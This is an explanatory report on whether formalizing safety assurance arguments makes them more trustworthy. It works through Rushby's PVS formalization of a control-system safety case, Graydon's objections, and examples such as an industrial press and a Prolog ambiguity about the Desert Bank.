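# Whether formalizing assurance arguments improves their trustworthiness

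## What an assurance argument is and three ways to formalize it

An assurance case is a documented argument, with supporting evidence, that a system has a critical property such as safety or security. A safety case is an assurance case whose top claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Some customers and regulators require one. Contractors to the UK military, for instance, must write a safety case and keep revising it for the life of the contract. The assurance argument is the reasoning in the case that links the evidence to the top claim. Engineers usually write it in ordinary language, as prose or as short sentences inside a diagram.

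The computer scientist John Rushby, an advocate of formalization, argued in *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010) that suitable formal notations could let software check assurance arguments. The leading critic is the safety researcher Patrick Graydon, who in *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) surveyed twenty papers on the idea and found that none gave substantial evidence of a benefit, or even of a problem that formal logic would solve. The earliest work in Graydon's survey, from 1992, had already suggested in passing that formal statements would let software detect inconsistencies in arguments.

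### A small example

*Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineers' organisation, includes a worked example about a fictional industrial press. The top claim is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in a particular plant. The example lists three operating hazards: the plunger could trap the operator's hands, the drive machinery could trap the operator's hands, and the drive machinery could trap the operator's upper body. Each hazard has a subclaim that the press sufficiently mitigates it.

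Two further claims support the subclaim about hands in the drive machinery. The first, that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, has an inspection report as evidence. The second, that the press halts safely if somebody tampers with the cage, has no evidence yet, and a note in the diagram marks it as needing more explanation. A separate argument is based on compliance with regulations and standards.

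Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s, is a widely used way to draw such an argument. The top claim goes in a rectangle, called a goal. A parallelogram below it, called a strategy, briefly describes how the argument proceeds, in this case "by addressing all identified operating hazards". Arrows with solid heads run down from the strategy to three more rectangles, one per hazard, and from there to the claims about the cage. A circle at the bottom, called a solution, cites the inspection report. The list of hazards goes in a rounded box to one side, connected by an arrow with a hollow head because it supplies context rather than support. Ovals hold assumptions and justifications. The 2021 version also lets a reviewer draw a defeater, which is a recorded doubt or objection aimed at one part of the argument, such as a report of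 a belt breaking through the cage.

The main rival to GSN is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a notation from the London firm Adelard. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, found that the two differ mostly in the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows, but that CAE puts more weight on the written justification for each step. GSN allows an author to join a claim directly to its subclaims without explaining why they suffice. Rushby worries that different readers will then supply different reasons. A side-claim is an extra premise that states the missing reason, namely why the subclaims are enough to establish the parent claim. For the press, an obvious side-claim is that the three listed hazards are the only ones.

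### The two jobs of a case

Rushby writes in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* that an assurance case serves both reasoning and communication. For reasoning, he wants the argument to approach the standards of mathematical proof, even where the evidence is equivocal. For communication, the argument has to help people understand the case, explore its details and challenge it.

According to Graydon, these people include the engineers who design the system, the assessors who judge it, operators who change a procedure, safety engineers who monitor the system in the field, and developers who modify it years later. Besides the verdict, many of them need to know what "adequately safe" means for this system, how the designers expected people to use it, and which dangers the designers took most seriously.

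Suppose that five years later, a plant manager wants a lighter cage so that mechanics can change the belts faster. The manager needs to be able to learn from the assurance case that the cage keeps hands out of the drive machinery, and that the inspection report describes the old cage. A formal argument that only a logician can read might be better reasoned and still not help this manager. The drawbacks of formalization therefore depend partly on who needs to read the argument.

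### Three senses of "formal"

Formalizing an argument means rewriting all or part of it in a notation with exact rules. Graydon points out that people mean three different things by this: fixing the syntax, replacing words with symbols, and replacing induction with deduction. A proposal can do one without the others, and much confusion in the literature seems to come from conflating them.

A **fixed syntax** limits which elements an argument may contain and how they may connect. GSN already has such rules, written in English. A strategy may point to a goal but not directly to a solution, and the arrows may not form a loop. A goal's text must be a full proposition, and a solution's text must be a noun phrase. A program could flag the mistake if the inspection report in the press argument were placed directly under the strategy, but the diagram would still pass the check if the report described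 a different press.

Some researchers have restated GSN's rules in mathematical notation so that tools can assemble diagrams or collapse parts of them. Even this limited formalization can introduce errors. Graydon noticed that one such restatement forbids one goal from supporting another, which GSN explicitly allows.

**Symbols in place of words.** This method rewrites the claims themselves in symbols. For example, the claim that the press halts if somebody tampers with the cage might become *tampered → halted*. The arrow has an exact meaning, but somebody still has to say in English what "tampered" and "halted" stand for. The formula is the same whether or not a single missing bolt counts as tampering, and whether "halted" means that the motor has cut out or that the plunger has stopped moving.

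**Deduction in place of induction.** In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The standard example is that all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal. This argument is deductive even though it contains no symbols. In an inductive argument, true premises make the conclusion likely, but new evidence can still overturn it. SCSC describes assurance arguments as generally inductive, as the press argument illustrates. It concludes that the press is safe because a search for hazards found three and all three were dealt with. An accident from a fourth hazard would refute that conclusion even if all three subclaims were true.

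An author can turn this step into a deduction by adding the side-claim as a premise. With symbols as well, the result looks like this:

```
Premise 1:   mitigated(plunger_hands)
Premise 2:   mitigated(drive_hands)
Premise 3:   mitigated(drive_body)
Premise 4:   for every h, if hazard(h), then h is
             plunger_hands, drive_hands or drive_body
Conclusion:  for every h, if hazard(h), then mitigated(h)
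```

The conclusion does not follow without Premise 4, which asserts hazard completeness, meaning that the safety case's list of hazards omits none that matters. To conclude further that "the press is acceptably safe", the argument needs another premise, that a press with all its hazards mitigated is acceptably safe. The GSN standard deliberately leaves "acceptably safe" undefined at the top of the diagram because the argument underneath is meant to supply its meaning, but a deductive version has to state the connection explicitly.

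Both sides agree that this move is possible and that some doubt remains after it. Graydon thinks it only shifts the induction elsewhere. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, thinks it is worth making because reviewers can then direct their doubts at the evidence for one explicit premise. That evidence includes how the analysts searched for hazards, how diligently they searched, and how well the method has worked before.

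### Valid, sound and fallacious arguments

Logicians have a pair of terms for what deduction does and does not deliver. An argument is valid if the conclusion would have to be true were the premises true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. "All men are blue-eyed; Socrates is a man; so Socrates is blue-eyed" is valid and unsound. The four-premise argument about the press is valid too. If a workpiece can shatter and throw metal at the operator, Premise 4 is false and the argument is unsound, though exactly as valid as before. (Usage in the field is loose. Rushby's 2010 paper speaks of checking "logical soundness" where the stricter word would be validity.)

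A theorem prover is software that derives conclusions from formal premises and checks each step. It can establish that an argument is valid, but Rushby says people must judge whether its premises, such as those about presses and cages, are true. An inductive argument is never valid in this strict sense, so a reviewer has to judge how strongly its premises support the conclusion. Rushby concedes that there is no generally accepted method for doing this, which is one reason he wants the reasoning steps to be deductive.

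A formal fallacy is an error visible in the form of an argument alone, even when meaningless symbols replace its terms. An example is the argument that if the cage is intact, nobody gets hurt; nobody has got hurt; therefore the cage is intact. The mistake remains when *p* and *q* replace the two statements, because "if *p* then *q*" and "*q*" do not yield "*p*". Circular reasoning is another formal fallacy. GSN's ban on loops excludes the crudest version of it, but does not exclude a circular argument that restates its conclusion in different words in a separate box.

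An informal fallacy is an error that people can detect only if they know what the terms mean. Graydon illustrates this with a three-line program in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Its premises are that the Desert Bank is a bank, that banks are adjacent to rivers, and that whatever is adjacent to a kind of thing is adjacent to each member of that kind. From these, Prolog validly derives that the Desert Bank is adjacent to a river. The error is that "bank" means a financial institution in the first premise and the edge of a river in the second, but the program uses the same symbol for both.

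How much a theorem prover would help depends on which kind of error is more common in real safety cases. It should find formal fallacies, but it will miss errors like the one in the Desert Bank example unless someone happens to notice them while formalizing the argument.

### Machine-readable and machine-checked

An assurance case is machine-readable if software can identify its claims, links and evidence, and a fixed syntax is enough for this. It is machine-checked if software has tested whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises, which generally requires symbols and deduction as well.

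The clearest example of a storage format is the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), from the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards consortium. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), now at version 2.4 in beta, describes the assurance case as a way for suppliers to exchange information with buyers, and operators with regulators. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* explains how to translate a diagram into the format. A goal becomes a "claim", labeled "needs support" if it still lacks an argument. A solution becomes a "reference" to an artifact, and an assumption becomes a claim labeled "assumed". Translating the press argument would preserve all its sentences and allow a different tool to open it. The translation would not test whether mitigating the three hazards is enough to make the press safe. The five ways OMG lists for software to conform to SACM also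 concern how cases are represented.

Tools can still be useful at this level. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) encodes the GSN standard as a structured vocabulary with 58 rules that software can apply. One of its sample queries looks for bottom-level claims with no evidence under them, and would find the claim about tampering in the press example. Under one of its rules, when somebody marks an assumption as invalid, the software marks whatever depends on it as invalid too. A person still has to mark the assumption first, and the paper lists as a limitation that the system does not verify the content of the statements. The software could be a real help with bookkeeping for an operator who maintains hundreds of claims, but a reader who hears that "the software found no problems" could easily think it had checked the content too.

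### What "more trustworthy" could mean

Whether formalization makes arguments more trustworthy depends on what "trustworthy" means. It could mean that conclusions are right more often, so that fewer of the systems whose safety cases pass review turn out to be unsafe. It could also mean that readers' confidence matches the merit of the case more closely, so that they believe strong cases and doubt weak ones.

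Rushby retells a puzzle of Bertrand Russell's in which a conclusion is right but confidence in it is misplaced. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes it. It is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. A safety case can have the same flaw if the system happens to be safe for reasons that the argument doesn't address.

Formalization could improve one without improving the other. For example, writing out Premise 4 might prompt the engineers to search again, find the shattering workpiece and fit a screen. The press would then be safer and the conclusion more likely to be true, even if the plant manager understood the case no better than before. Or the label "machine-checked" might make assessors more confident in every case that carries it, weak or strong. This second possibility deserves some weight, because assurance cases are already prone to confirmation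 bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Rushby calls this bias the main objection to assurance cases.

The first kind of trustworthiness is nearly impossible to measure directly for the most critical systems. US guidance for airliners mentions a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing, and such failures are too rare for researchers to compare two styles of argument by counting accidents. They have to use indirect measures instead, such as the number of errors in an argument, how many of them reviewers catch, and how far assessors agree. Graydon acknowledges that assessors who agree may all be wrong, but wide disagreement means that at least some of them are.

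## What a theorem prover checks in a safety argument

As an example, Rushby's 2010 paper formalizes a safety argument short enough to follow line by line, and makes it deductive. The argument comes from Michael Holloway's *Safety Case Notations* (2008), which presents it in five text formats for people who, like Holloway, find diagrams hard to use. One format imitates a school geometry proof but uses "establish" instead of "prove", because Holloway thinks safety arguments are rarely, if ever, deductive.

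The top claim is that a control system is acceptably safe. A hazard analysis found three hazards, which Holloway calls H1, H2 and H3 but does not describe.

- **H1:** the developers eliminated it, and a formal verification (a mathematical proof about the design) is the evidence.
- **H2:** this hazard is catastrophic, so its probability may not exceed one in a million per year. The evidence is a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it.
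- **H3:** this hazard is major, with a limit of one in a thousand per year, and it also has a fault tree.

A separate branch concerns integrity levels, which are grades of rigor in software development. Process records show that the developers built the primary protection system to level 4 and the secondary one to level 2.

### From sentences to symbols

Rushby replaces the main claims with a few symbols.

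| Symbol | Meaning that people attach to it |
|---|---|
| `appropriate(claim, system, context)` | The safety claim suits this system in this setting |
| `allhazards(claim, system, context)` | The set of all hazards relevant to the claim |
| `handles(system, h)` | The system eliminates hazard h or sufficiently mitigates it |
| `safe(claim, system, context)` | The system is acceptably safe |

One axiom, meaning a statement that the prover takes as given, ties them together. In slightly simplified notation:

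```
if    appropriate(claim, system, context)
and   for every h in allhazards(claim, system, context),
          handles(system, h)
then  safe(claim, system, context)
```

Under the axiom, a system is safe if the claim is suitable and the system handles every relevant hazard. Rushby does not prove the axiom. It expresses a general tactic for safety cases, which is to list the hazards and deal with each one, and anyone who uses the axiom has accepted that tactic.

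The prover does not use the meanings in the right-hand column. `appropriate`, `handles` and `safe` are uninterpreted predicates, and `allhazards` is an uninterpreted function, so the prover can use them only in the ways that the axioms allow. Numbers and `<=` do have built-in meanings. Replacing `handles` with `paints` and `safe` with `blue` throughout would leave every proof valid. Rushby regards this separation of reasoning from subject matter as a principle of logic. Anyone who accepts A, and accepts that A implies B, has to accept B whatever the letters stand for.

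The symbols in a verified proof can be given very different meanings. Rushby (2013), in *The Ontological Argument in PVS*, verified an eleventh-century proof that God exists. The formal conclusion is that the greatest being "really exists", where "really exists" is an uninterpreted predicate. Rushby then reinterpreted beings as the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, "greater than" as "less than", and "really exists" as "is less than 4". All the axioms are still true on this reading, and the theorem means that 0 is less than 4. Rushby doesn't think this freedom undermines the verification of real systems, since engineers need only satisfy themselves that the axioms are true of their system, but the theorem prover can't check this for them.

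### How a reviewer's judgement enters the proof

A prover cannot read a hazard analysis and decide whether it is any good. Rushby therefore gives each supporting document a name and introduces a predicate, `good_doc`, to record that reviewers find the document adequate. The documents then support claims through axioms such as these:

```
if good_doc(approp_claim_doc)
    then appropriate(claim, system, context)

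if good_doc(hazard_doc)
    then allhazards(claim, system, context) = {H1, H2, H3}
```

Reviewers who are satisfied with the hazard analysis add `good_doc(hazard_doc)` as another axiom, and the prover derives that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards. Rushby admits that this deduction is trivial, but he wants it to record that the document exists, which claim it supports, and that somebody judged it adequate. Variants of `good_doc` could distinguish the developers' judgement from that of independent reviewers.

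*Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2013) describes the step more bluntly, as a proof rule equivalent to "because an expert says so". In a later version, *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015) accepts evidence as a premise once its credibility passes some threshold. Either way, a degree of confidence is reduced to "true" before the prover runs, so a reviewer who is barely persuaded adds the same line as one who has no doubts.

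### Proving that the system handles H2

The part of the argument about H2 needs seven axioms. The labels are added here for reference.

```
A1  if good_doc(hazard_doc) then severity(H2) = catastrophic
A2  max_prob(catastrophic) = 1/1000000
A3  sil(catastrophic) = 5
A4  if good_doc(H2_fta_doc) then fta(system, H2) <= 1/1000000
A5  if good_doc(H2_integrity_doc) then integrity(system, H2) = 5
A6  mitigate(s, h) holds exactly when
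        fta(s, h) <= max_prob(severity(h))
        and integrity(s, h) >= sil(severity(h))
A7  if mitigate(s, h) then handles(s, h)
```

Here `max_prob` gives the highest tolerable probability for a hazard of a given severity, and `sil` gives the lowest acceptable integrity level. `fta(s, h)` is the probability of hazard h in system s according to the fault tree, and `integrity(s, h)` is the level to which the developers built the relevant software. A6 and A7 apply to any system s and hazard h, while the other axioms concern this case.

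Suppose that reviewers have accepted the hazard analysis, the fault tree and the integrity document. The proof then runs as follows.

1. By A1, the severity of H2 is catastrophic.
2. By A2 and A3, the probability of H2 must therefore be at most 1/1,000,000, and its software must have integrity level 5 or higher.
3. By A4, the fault tree probability is at most 1/1,000,000, which meets the limit.
4. By A5, the integrity level is 5, which meets the requirement.
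5. Both conditions in A6 hold, so `mitigate(system, H2)` is true.
6. By A7, `handles(system, H2)` is true.

H3 follows the same pattern, and H1 uses a separate rule for hazards that the developers have eliminated. The hazard-list axiom reduces "every h in allhazards" to these three cases. From these cases and `appropriate`, the top-level axiom yields `safe(claim, system, context)`.

Holloway used an integrity level of 4 for the primary protection system, but Rushby writes 5 "in some scale". The difference does not affect the proof, which would succeed with any number as long as A3 and A5 contained the same one.

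Rushby also moved the integrity levels, which Holloway had put in their own branch directly under the top claim. A6 makes them a condition for mitigating each hazard. Rushby explained the problem when he formalized the argument again in 2013, in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*. As soon as he began, he noticed that the paragraph on integrity levels did not connect properly with the rest. He guessed that the fault tree for H2 assumed a low failure rate for the primary system's software, and that level 4 was supposed to ensure this. He found the gap while translating the prose, before any software had checked the argument, but he was looking because he needed to produce a complete proof.

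### What PVS returns

Rushby used PVS, a verification system from his institute, SRI International. PVS accepts the example almost exactly as he wrote it, and the check takes seconds. No program can settle every question in a logic with "for every" and "there exists", but this argument uses them only in elementary ways. The remaining work is substitution and comparing numbers, which modern provers do very quickly.

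Before attempting a proof, PVS checks that each symbol has arguments of the right type, so it would reject a formula with a hazard where a system belongs. After a successful proof, it can report everything the proof depends on. Rushby prints the full report for the proof that God exists. It shows that the chain of proofs is complete and lists three supporting theorems, three axioms and six definitions.

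For a fuller version of the control-system argument, PVS listed the rules of argument that the proof had used, which covered enumerating, eliminating and mitigating hazards, and the limits for each severity. It also listed the `good_doc` axioms, which covered the suitability of the claim, the identification of the hazards and their severities, the elimination of H1, the probabilities of H2 and H3, and the integrity of the software. If H3 has the same kinds of document as H2, there are seven documents in total.

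This list is arguably more useful than the verdict, because a reviewer can see from it exactly which judgements the conclusion depends on. Any document missing from the list was not needed for the proof.

### What happens when the argument changes

The table below is this report's own analysis, derived by hand from Rushby's 2010 axioms without running PVS. Each row shows one change to the original argument.

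| Change | Does the proof of safety succeed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The fault tree shows only that H2 is at most 5 in a million per year | No | The bound is too weak to meet the limit of 1 in a million |
| Nobody has supplied an integrity document for H2 | No | No axiom fixes the integrity level |
| The hazard list omits H3 | Yes, with less to prove | The top-level axiom now covers only H1 and H2 |
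| Reviewers accept a poor hazard analysis | Yes | Their assent adds the same axiom as before |
| The fault tree gives H2's probability per hour, but the limit is per year | Yes | The formulas contain the number without its unit |
| One axiom makes H2 catastrophic and another makes it major | Yes, and so does a proof of any other statement | The axioms contradict each other |

The two failures are useful, but they do not show that the system is unsafe. They show only that the prover did not derive the conclusion from these premises. A probability of at most 5 in a million could still be below 1 in a million, and A7 does not rule out some other way of handling H2. The prover would also give the same result for the missing document if it existed but nobody had read it, or if reviewers had read and rejected it.

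Engineers could repair the first failure by improving the system or doing a better analysis, but the proof would also succeed if somebody changed the limit in A2 to 5 in a million. Rushby states A2 and A3 as plain facts, so they do not even depend on a `good_doc` signature. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) makes the general point that a proof gives assurance only if people fix the formal system before they choose the statement to prove. Otherwise they could choose axioms to suit any conclusion. PVS would still list A2 among the axioms used, so a reviewer who compared the old limit with the new one could catch the change.

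A probability of one in a million per hour comes to nearly 1% over a year of continuous operation, almost 9,000 times the limit. A formalization could guard against this mistake by attaching units to its numbers, but somebody would have to think of doing so. More generally, a prover can check only the details that the translation preserves. The rule printed for H2 and H3 in Rushby's 2013 version includes severity and integrity level but not the fault tree's probability, so under that rule alone even the figure of 5 in a million would pass.

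### The logic of a complete hazard list

Omitting H3 makes the safety argument easier to prove. The condition "for every h" imposes one obligation per hazard, so omitting a hazard only removes an obligation. Without H3, the argument no longer needs that hazard's fault tree and integrity document, which reduces the number of signatures from seven to five.

In the extreme case, the reviewers accept an analysis that found no hazards. PVS follows the standard convention that a statement about every member of an empty set is true, so the proof of safety then needs only two signatures, one for the suitability of the claim and one for the hazard analysis. A team that searches carelessly for hazards will therefore find the proof easier than a careful team does.

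Rushby also considers expressing completeness with a predicate, `ishazard`, that picks out the real hazards from all possible ones. This is close to the fourth premise in the earlier argument about the industrial press. He considers the two versions almost equivalent as logic, but prefers `allhazards` because the alternative suggests that there is an objective set of potential hazards, which he denies. His version hides the "mystery" of identifying hazards inside the function `allhazards`, and a document explains how people identified them. The prover cannot detect a missing hazard in either version.

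In an example from the 2013 version, PVS had proved that the system was safe given H1, H2 and H3. Rushby then imagines skeptical reviewers asking whether H2 and H3 could occur together, since a primary and a secondary protection system might both fail at once. He adds this joint event as H23, a catastrophic hazard.

In Rushby's example, the developers respond by adding an axiom that a system which handles H2 and H3 separately also handles H23, and the proof succeeds again. The reviewers are not convinced, so they activate the axiom's defeater, a true-or-false condition that Rushby builds into the formula. This switches the axiom off, and the proof fails. The developers then add evidence that a similar system handled a similar hazard in the past, and the proof succeeds until the reviewers switch that off too. Finally, both sides agree that the axiom and the evidence are good enough together.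 They express this as a constraint that at most one of the two defeaters is true, and the proof succeeds.

At each stage, PVS showed whether the conclusion still followed from the premises the reviewers were willing to accept, which would be hard to track by hand in a case with hundreds of premises. But a person who knew something about protection systems suggested that H2 and H3 might coincide, and decided that two doubtful reasons together made one good one.

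### Contradictory premises

Suppose one analyst records the severity of H2 as "catastrophic" and another records it as "major". Since H2 has only one severity, the prover can infer that catastrophic and major are the same. They must then have the same probability limit, so 1/1,000,000 equals 1/1,000. This contradicts arithmetic, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The prover could certify that the system is safe without using any fault trees, and could also certify that it is unsafe. Kang and Kim therefore make consistency a condition of assurance.

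Rushby describes a separate test for whether the axioms contradict one another. An engineer gives every symbol a concrete meaning and proves that all the axioms are true under that interpretation, which shows that they are consistent. To test the God argument this way, Rushby reinterpreted its beings as numbers. PVS supports the method by generating one proof obligation for each axiom.

For the control system, the engineer could imagine a system in which every document is good, every fault tree gives a probability of zero and the integrity levels are as required. All the original axioms are true of this imaginary system, so they are consistent. No system could satisfy axioms that give H2 both severities. Consistency does not show that the axioms are true of the real control system. Rushby could see by inspection that his small 2013 example stayed consistent as he switched premises on and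 off, but he thinks larger examples will need an automatic check.

Later work looks for conflicts between the statements themselves. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024), which Rushby co-wrote, presents a method in which the person writing the case labels the object, property and environment in each statement, and software turns the labels into logical rules. The introductory example is a case that a student named Tim is a safe driver. One claim is that Tim has had no accidents, but a testimonial offered as evidence of his good driving mentions a minor one that never reached the official record. A rule could flag this conflict, but only if somebody had encoded the accident as well as the praise.

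### The Desert Bank

Errors of meaning can survive even when the premises are consistent and each one looks true, as in the Desert Bank example. Graydon's program reads:

```
is_a(desert_bank, bank).       % the Desert Bank is a bank
adjacent(bank, river).         % banks are adjacent to rivers
adjacent(X, Y) :-              % X is adjacent to Y if...
    is_a(X, Z),                % ...X is a Z, and
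    adjacent(Z, Y).            % ...Z is adjacent to Y
```

To check whether the Desert Bank is adjacent to a river, Prolog sets X to `desert_bank` and Y to `river` in the last rule. It then searches for a Z such that the Desert Bank is a Z and a Z is adjacent to a river. The first line supplies `bank` for Z, the second line confirms that a bank is adjacent to a river, and Prolog returns yes.

A person who noticed that "bank" has two meanings could write `bank_company` in the first line and `bank_of_river` in the second. The proof would then fail because no single Z fits both. But the original program contains nothing that would let Prolog distinguish the two meanings.

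The control-system argument has a more plausible version of the confusion between a financial bank and a riverbank. The constant `system` appears in both A4 and A5. If the fault tree describes last year's hardware and the integrity document describes this year's software, then `system` refers to two different things, and the proof treats them as one. Each document might be excellent, and reviewers who read them separately could sign both in good faith.

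Graydon concludes from this kind of error that people cannot safely review only the informal parts of a partly formal argument. His example is a premise about how long a program takes to run, based on measurements that assumed no interruptions. Whether that assumption matters depends on how the rest of the argument uses the figure, so the reviewer has to read the formal part too.

The same limit applies to Lean, another theorem prover. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), Lean checks the derivations, but a reader still has to trust Lean's core, the definitions that people encoded, and the stated assumptions that connect the result to a deployed system. The Desert Bank proof fails because its definitions do not match the world.

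### Which errors the check catches

A validity check would catch six of the eight formal fallacies in a textbook list that Graydon cites. Three are mistakes with "all" and "some", such as going from "all catastrophic hazards need level 5" to "everything that needs level 5 is a catastrophic hazard". Two are mistakes with "if", like the one about the intact cage in the press example. The sixth is a conclusion that contradicts a premise, which the prover could not derive unless the premises were inconsistent.

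The remaining two can pass the prover's check. One is incompatible premises, as with the two severities of H2. The other is begging the question, where the conclusion is already among the premises. A circular argument is valid because a statement always follows from itself.

One earlier version of the proof that God exists includes the premise that for anything that does not really exist, there is something greater. It follows that the greatest thing really exists. Rushby credits the philosopher Paweł Garbacz with noticing that, given the other assumptions, the premise also follows from the conclusion. PVS can confirm this circularity if someone asks it to prove the premise from the conclusion, but an ordinary proof of the theorem does not reveal it. Rushby used stronger premises to avoid formal circularity, but still judged that his version nearly assumes its conclusion.

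The crudest equivalent in a safety case would be an axiom that the control system is safe if `good_doc(summary_doc)` is true. One signature would then be enough to prove the top claim. Anyone who read the axioms would see the problem immediately, but circular reasoning is much harder to spot when it runs through several definitions and premises, as it does in the God argument.

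## The objection that the hard judgements stay informal, and the replies

Graydon and Rushby agree on most of what a theorem prover cannot do, including telling whether a list of hazards is complete or whether a fault tree is any good. They disagree about whether the rest is worth formalizing when people still have to make those judgements. Graydon objects that formalization only moves the uncertainty elsewhere, that people cannot review informal premises apart from the formal argument that uses them, and that many readers cannot follow the symbols. Rushby replies to each objection, but his position has also changed. Since 2020 he and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of Adelard, have promoted a method that uses deduction without the symbols.

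### Moving the uncertainty into a premise

Graydon's first objection concerns the step from the hazards a team found to all hazards, which the press argument also takes. Most safety arguments take this step on the premise that the team searched adequately. Changing that premise to "all hazards have been identified" makes the step deductive, but Graydon says this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction". The only reason to believe the new premise is still the adequate search, so the doubt is as large as before.

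In Graydon's example of a harmless argument of this kind, a householder looks in her garage, sees no car and concludes that there is none. Her conclusion deserves belief to the extent that her search was adequate. One look is enough to rule out a car, but it is poor evidence that there is no mouse. Hazards in a complicated system are more like mice, and adding a premise that all of them have been found does not improve the search.

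The uncertainty can also end up in a rule. Graydon imagines a formal argument with the rule that software meets its deadlines if people have reviewed the code and the unit tests have passed. A prover would apply this rule like any other, although code review and unit tests are weak evidence about timing. Formalizing the argument turns what would have been a bad step into a false premise, which a person still has to catch.

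Rushby accepts that formalization moves the uncertainty to the premises, and regards this as its purpose. He distinguishes logic doubt, about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, from epistemic doubt, about whether the premises describe the system accurately and completely. A prover can largely eliminate logic doubt, leaving reviewers free to concentrate on epistemic doubt. He concedes that justifying the premise "these are all the hazards" would be a major part of the safety case and would lie outside the formal verification.

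Two years later, Rushby argued more directly that doubt belongs in a premise rather than in a step. Take an inductive step in which some subclaims, *p1* to *pn*, suggest a conclusion *c*. Presumably some missing premise *a* would make the step deductive:

```
Inductive:   p1 and p2 and ... and pn          suggest   c
Repaired:    a and p1 and p2 and ... and pn    imply     c
```

Rushby thinks that an inductive step must be fallacious if nobody can imagine a premise *a* that would make it deductive. If the author knows anything about *a*, leaving it out would be irresponsible. An author who leaves the step inductive must therefore be ignorant of *a*, and so cannot estimate how much doubt *a* represents.

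The last part of this argument seems too quick, because people can often estimate the size of a gap without knowing what is in it. Suppose a company learns from later incidents that its hazard analyses have missed about one hazard in twenty. It then has a fair idea of how far to trust the next analysis, even though it can't tell which hazard that analysis will miss. Rushby could reasonably answer that the company should cite this record as evidence about hazard completeness. But then the disagreement is about where to record the estimate, which can be made in either style.

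Rushby comes close to granting this when he discusses DO-178C, the guidelines for civil aircraft software, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software and only 26 for a much less critical level. He allows an author to accept a claim on weaker evidence when less is at stake. He disapproves of using the same evidence to support a weaker claim that then only suggests the next conclusion. He acknowledges that the two approaches might look the same, and says he prefers the first on the "pragmatic" grounds that a rigorous procedure exists for evaluating deductive steps but not inductive ones.

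That reason is modest but respectable, since an author can choose premises that are easy to review. Rushby gives the example of a car's braking system. An engineer's simulation contains equations for the exact deceleration in any circumstances, but the safety argument may need only the maximum stopping distance. Reviewers should find it easier to settle their doubts about one limit than about all the equations behind it.

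### Reviewing the premises separately

In a 2010 passage that Graydon quotes, Rushby hoped that mechanical checking would preserve "the precious resource of expert human review" for the parts of a case that need it. Experts save time this way only if they can judge the premises without following the formal argument, and Graydon denies that they can. For example, ignoring interruptions when measuring a program's running time is harmless only if another part of the argument adds time for them.

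How much evidence is enough also depends on what would happen if the claim were false, so the assessor needs to know which other claims depend on it. In a GSN diagram, the assessor can find these by following the arrows. Rushby's alternative is to delete the premise, rerun the prover and see what fails. Graydon points out that evidence about running time is likely to be wrong by some amount rather than simply wrong. Deleting the premise shows whether the proof needs it, but not whether a 5% error would matter. An assessor could test that by rerunning the proof with a figure 5% higher, but not for a premise such as "reviewers found the hazard analysis adequate", which has no figure to change.

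Rushby replies that people have to review large cases in pieces because nobody can comprehend them whole. Deductive steps let them do this in two passes. They first check that the subclaims in each step imply the parent claim, and then check that each claim means the same thing where the case establishes it and where the case uses it. An inductive step spoils this procedure because it leaves a gap between the subclaims and the parent claim. If its author thinks the gap is insignificant, the step might as well be deductive. If something elsewhere in the case covers the gap, the reviewer has to find it.

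The second pass is a good answer to the problem of the interrupted program. Suppose the measurements establish that a task takes at most 250 milliseconds when nothing interrupts it, and a later step uses the claim without that condition. Somebody who compares the two will see the difference. But that person has to read both the informal evidence and the formal step that uses it, which is what Graydon said reviewers must do. Rushby's procedure replaces one reading of the entire case with many readings of neighboring parts. This reduces the work of reviewing, but by less than leaving the formal part to the machine would.

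Rushby also hopes that reviewers will explore the argument by asking "what if". In the protection-system example, they do this by switching premises off to see whether the proof of safety still succeeds. Rushby describes how they can also work backwards, using a standard example from logic: Tweety is a bird, and birds can fly, so Tweety can fly. A reviewer who suspects that Tweety cannot fly asserts this and asks the software for an explanation, such as that Tweety is an exception to the rule. Engineers diagnose faulty machines in a similar way, by asserting the observed failure and looking for components that could explain it.

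For a safety case, the reviewer could assume that the system is unsafe and look for the premises that might be wrong. If each claim has one line of support and every subclaim is necessary, any premise could be the wrong one, which the reviewer could have learned from the diagram. The software is more useful when a claim has alternative lines of support, as the claim that the protection system was safe did once the developers had offered both their process evidence and their experience with a similar system.

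### Readers who do not know the notation

Graydon illustrates the third objection with the claim that an aircraft's thrust reversers are inhibited when the aircraft is not on the ground. In symbols this becomes `¬on_grnd ⇒ ¬threv_en`. Software engineers learn such notation at university, but managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may not. Besides the inconvenience, Graydon is concerned that formalizing the argument makes the system less safe if people who misread it make more dangerous mistakes than the prover finds.

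Some advocates of formalization shared this worry. Graydon's survey includes Julien Brunel and Jacques Cazin, who proposed writing claims in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time. They acknowledged that they ultimately had to convince certification authorities, not specialists in that logic. Another group generated safety cases automatically from proofs and found the direct conversion far from satisfactory because the proofs contained too much detail.

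A third group in the survey, Charles Haley and colleagues, divided their security arguments into a formal outer part and an informal inner part. In their example, one formal premise is that anyone who provides valid human resources (HR) credentials works in that department. The inner argument supports this premise by claiming that administrators give the credentials only to HR staff, in person, and that the administrators are honest and reliable. It also records a possible rebuttal, that a member of HR might be dishonest.

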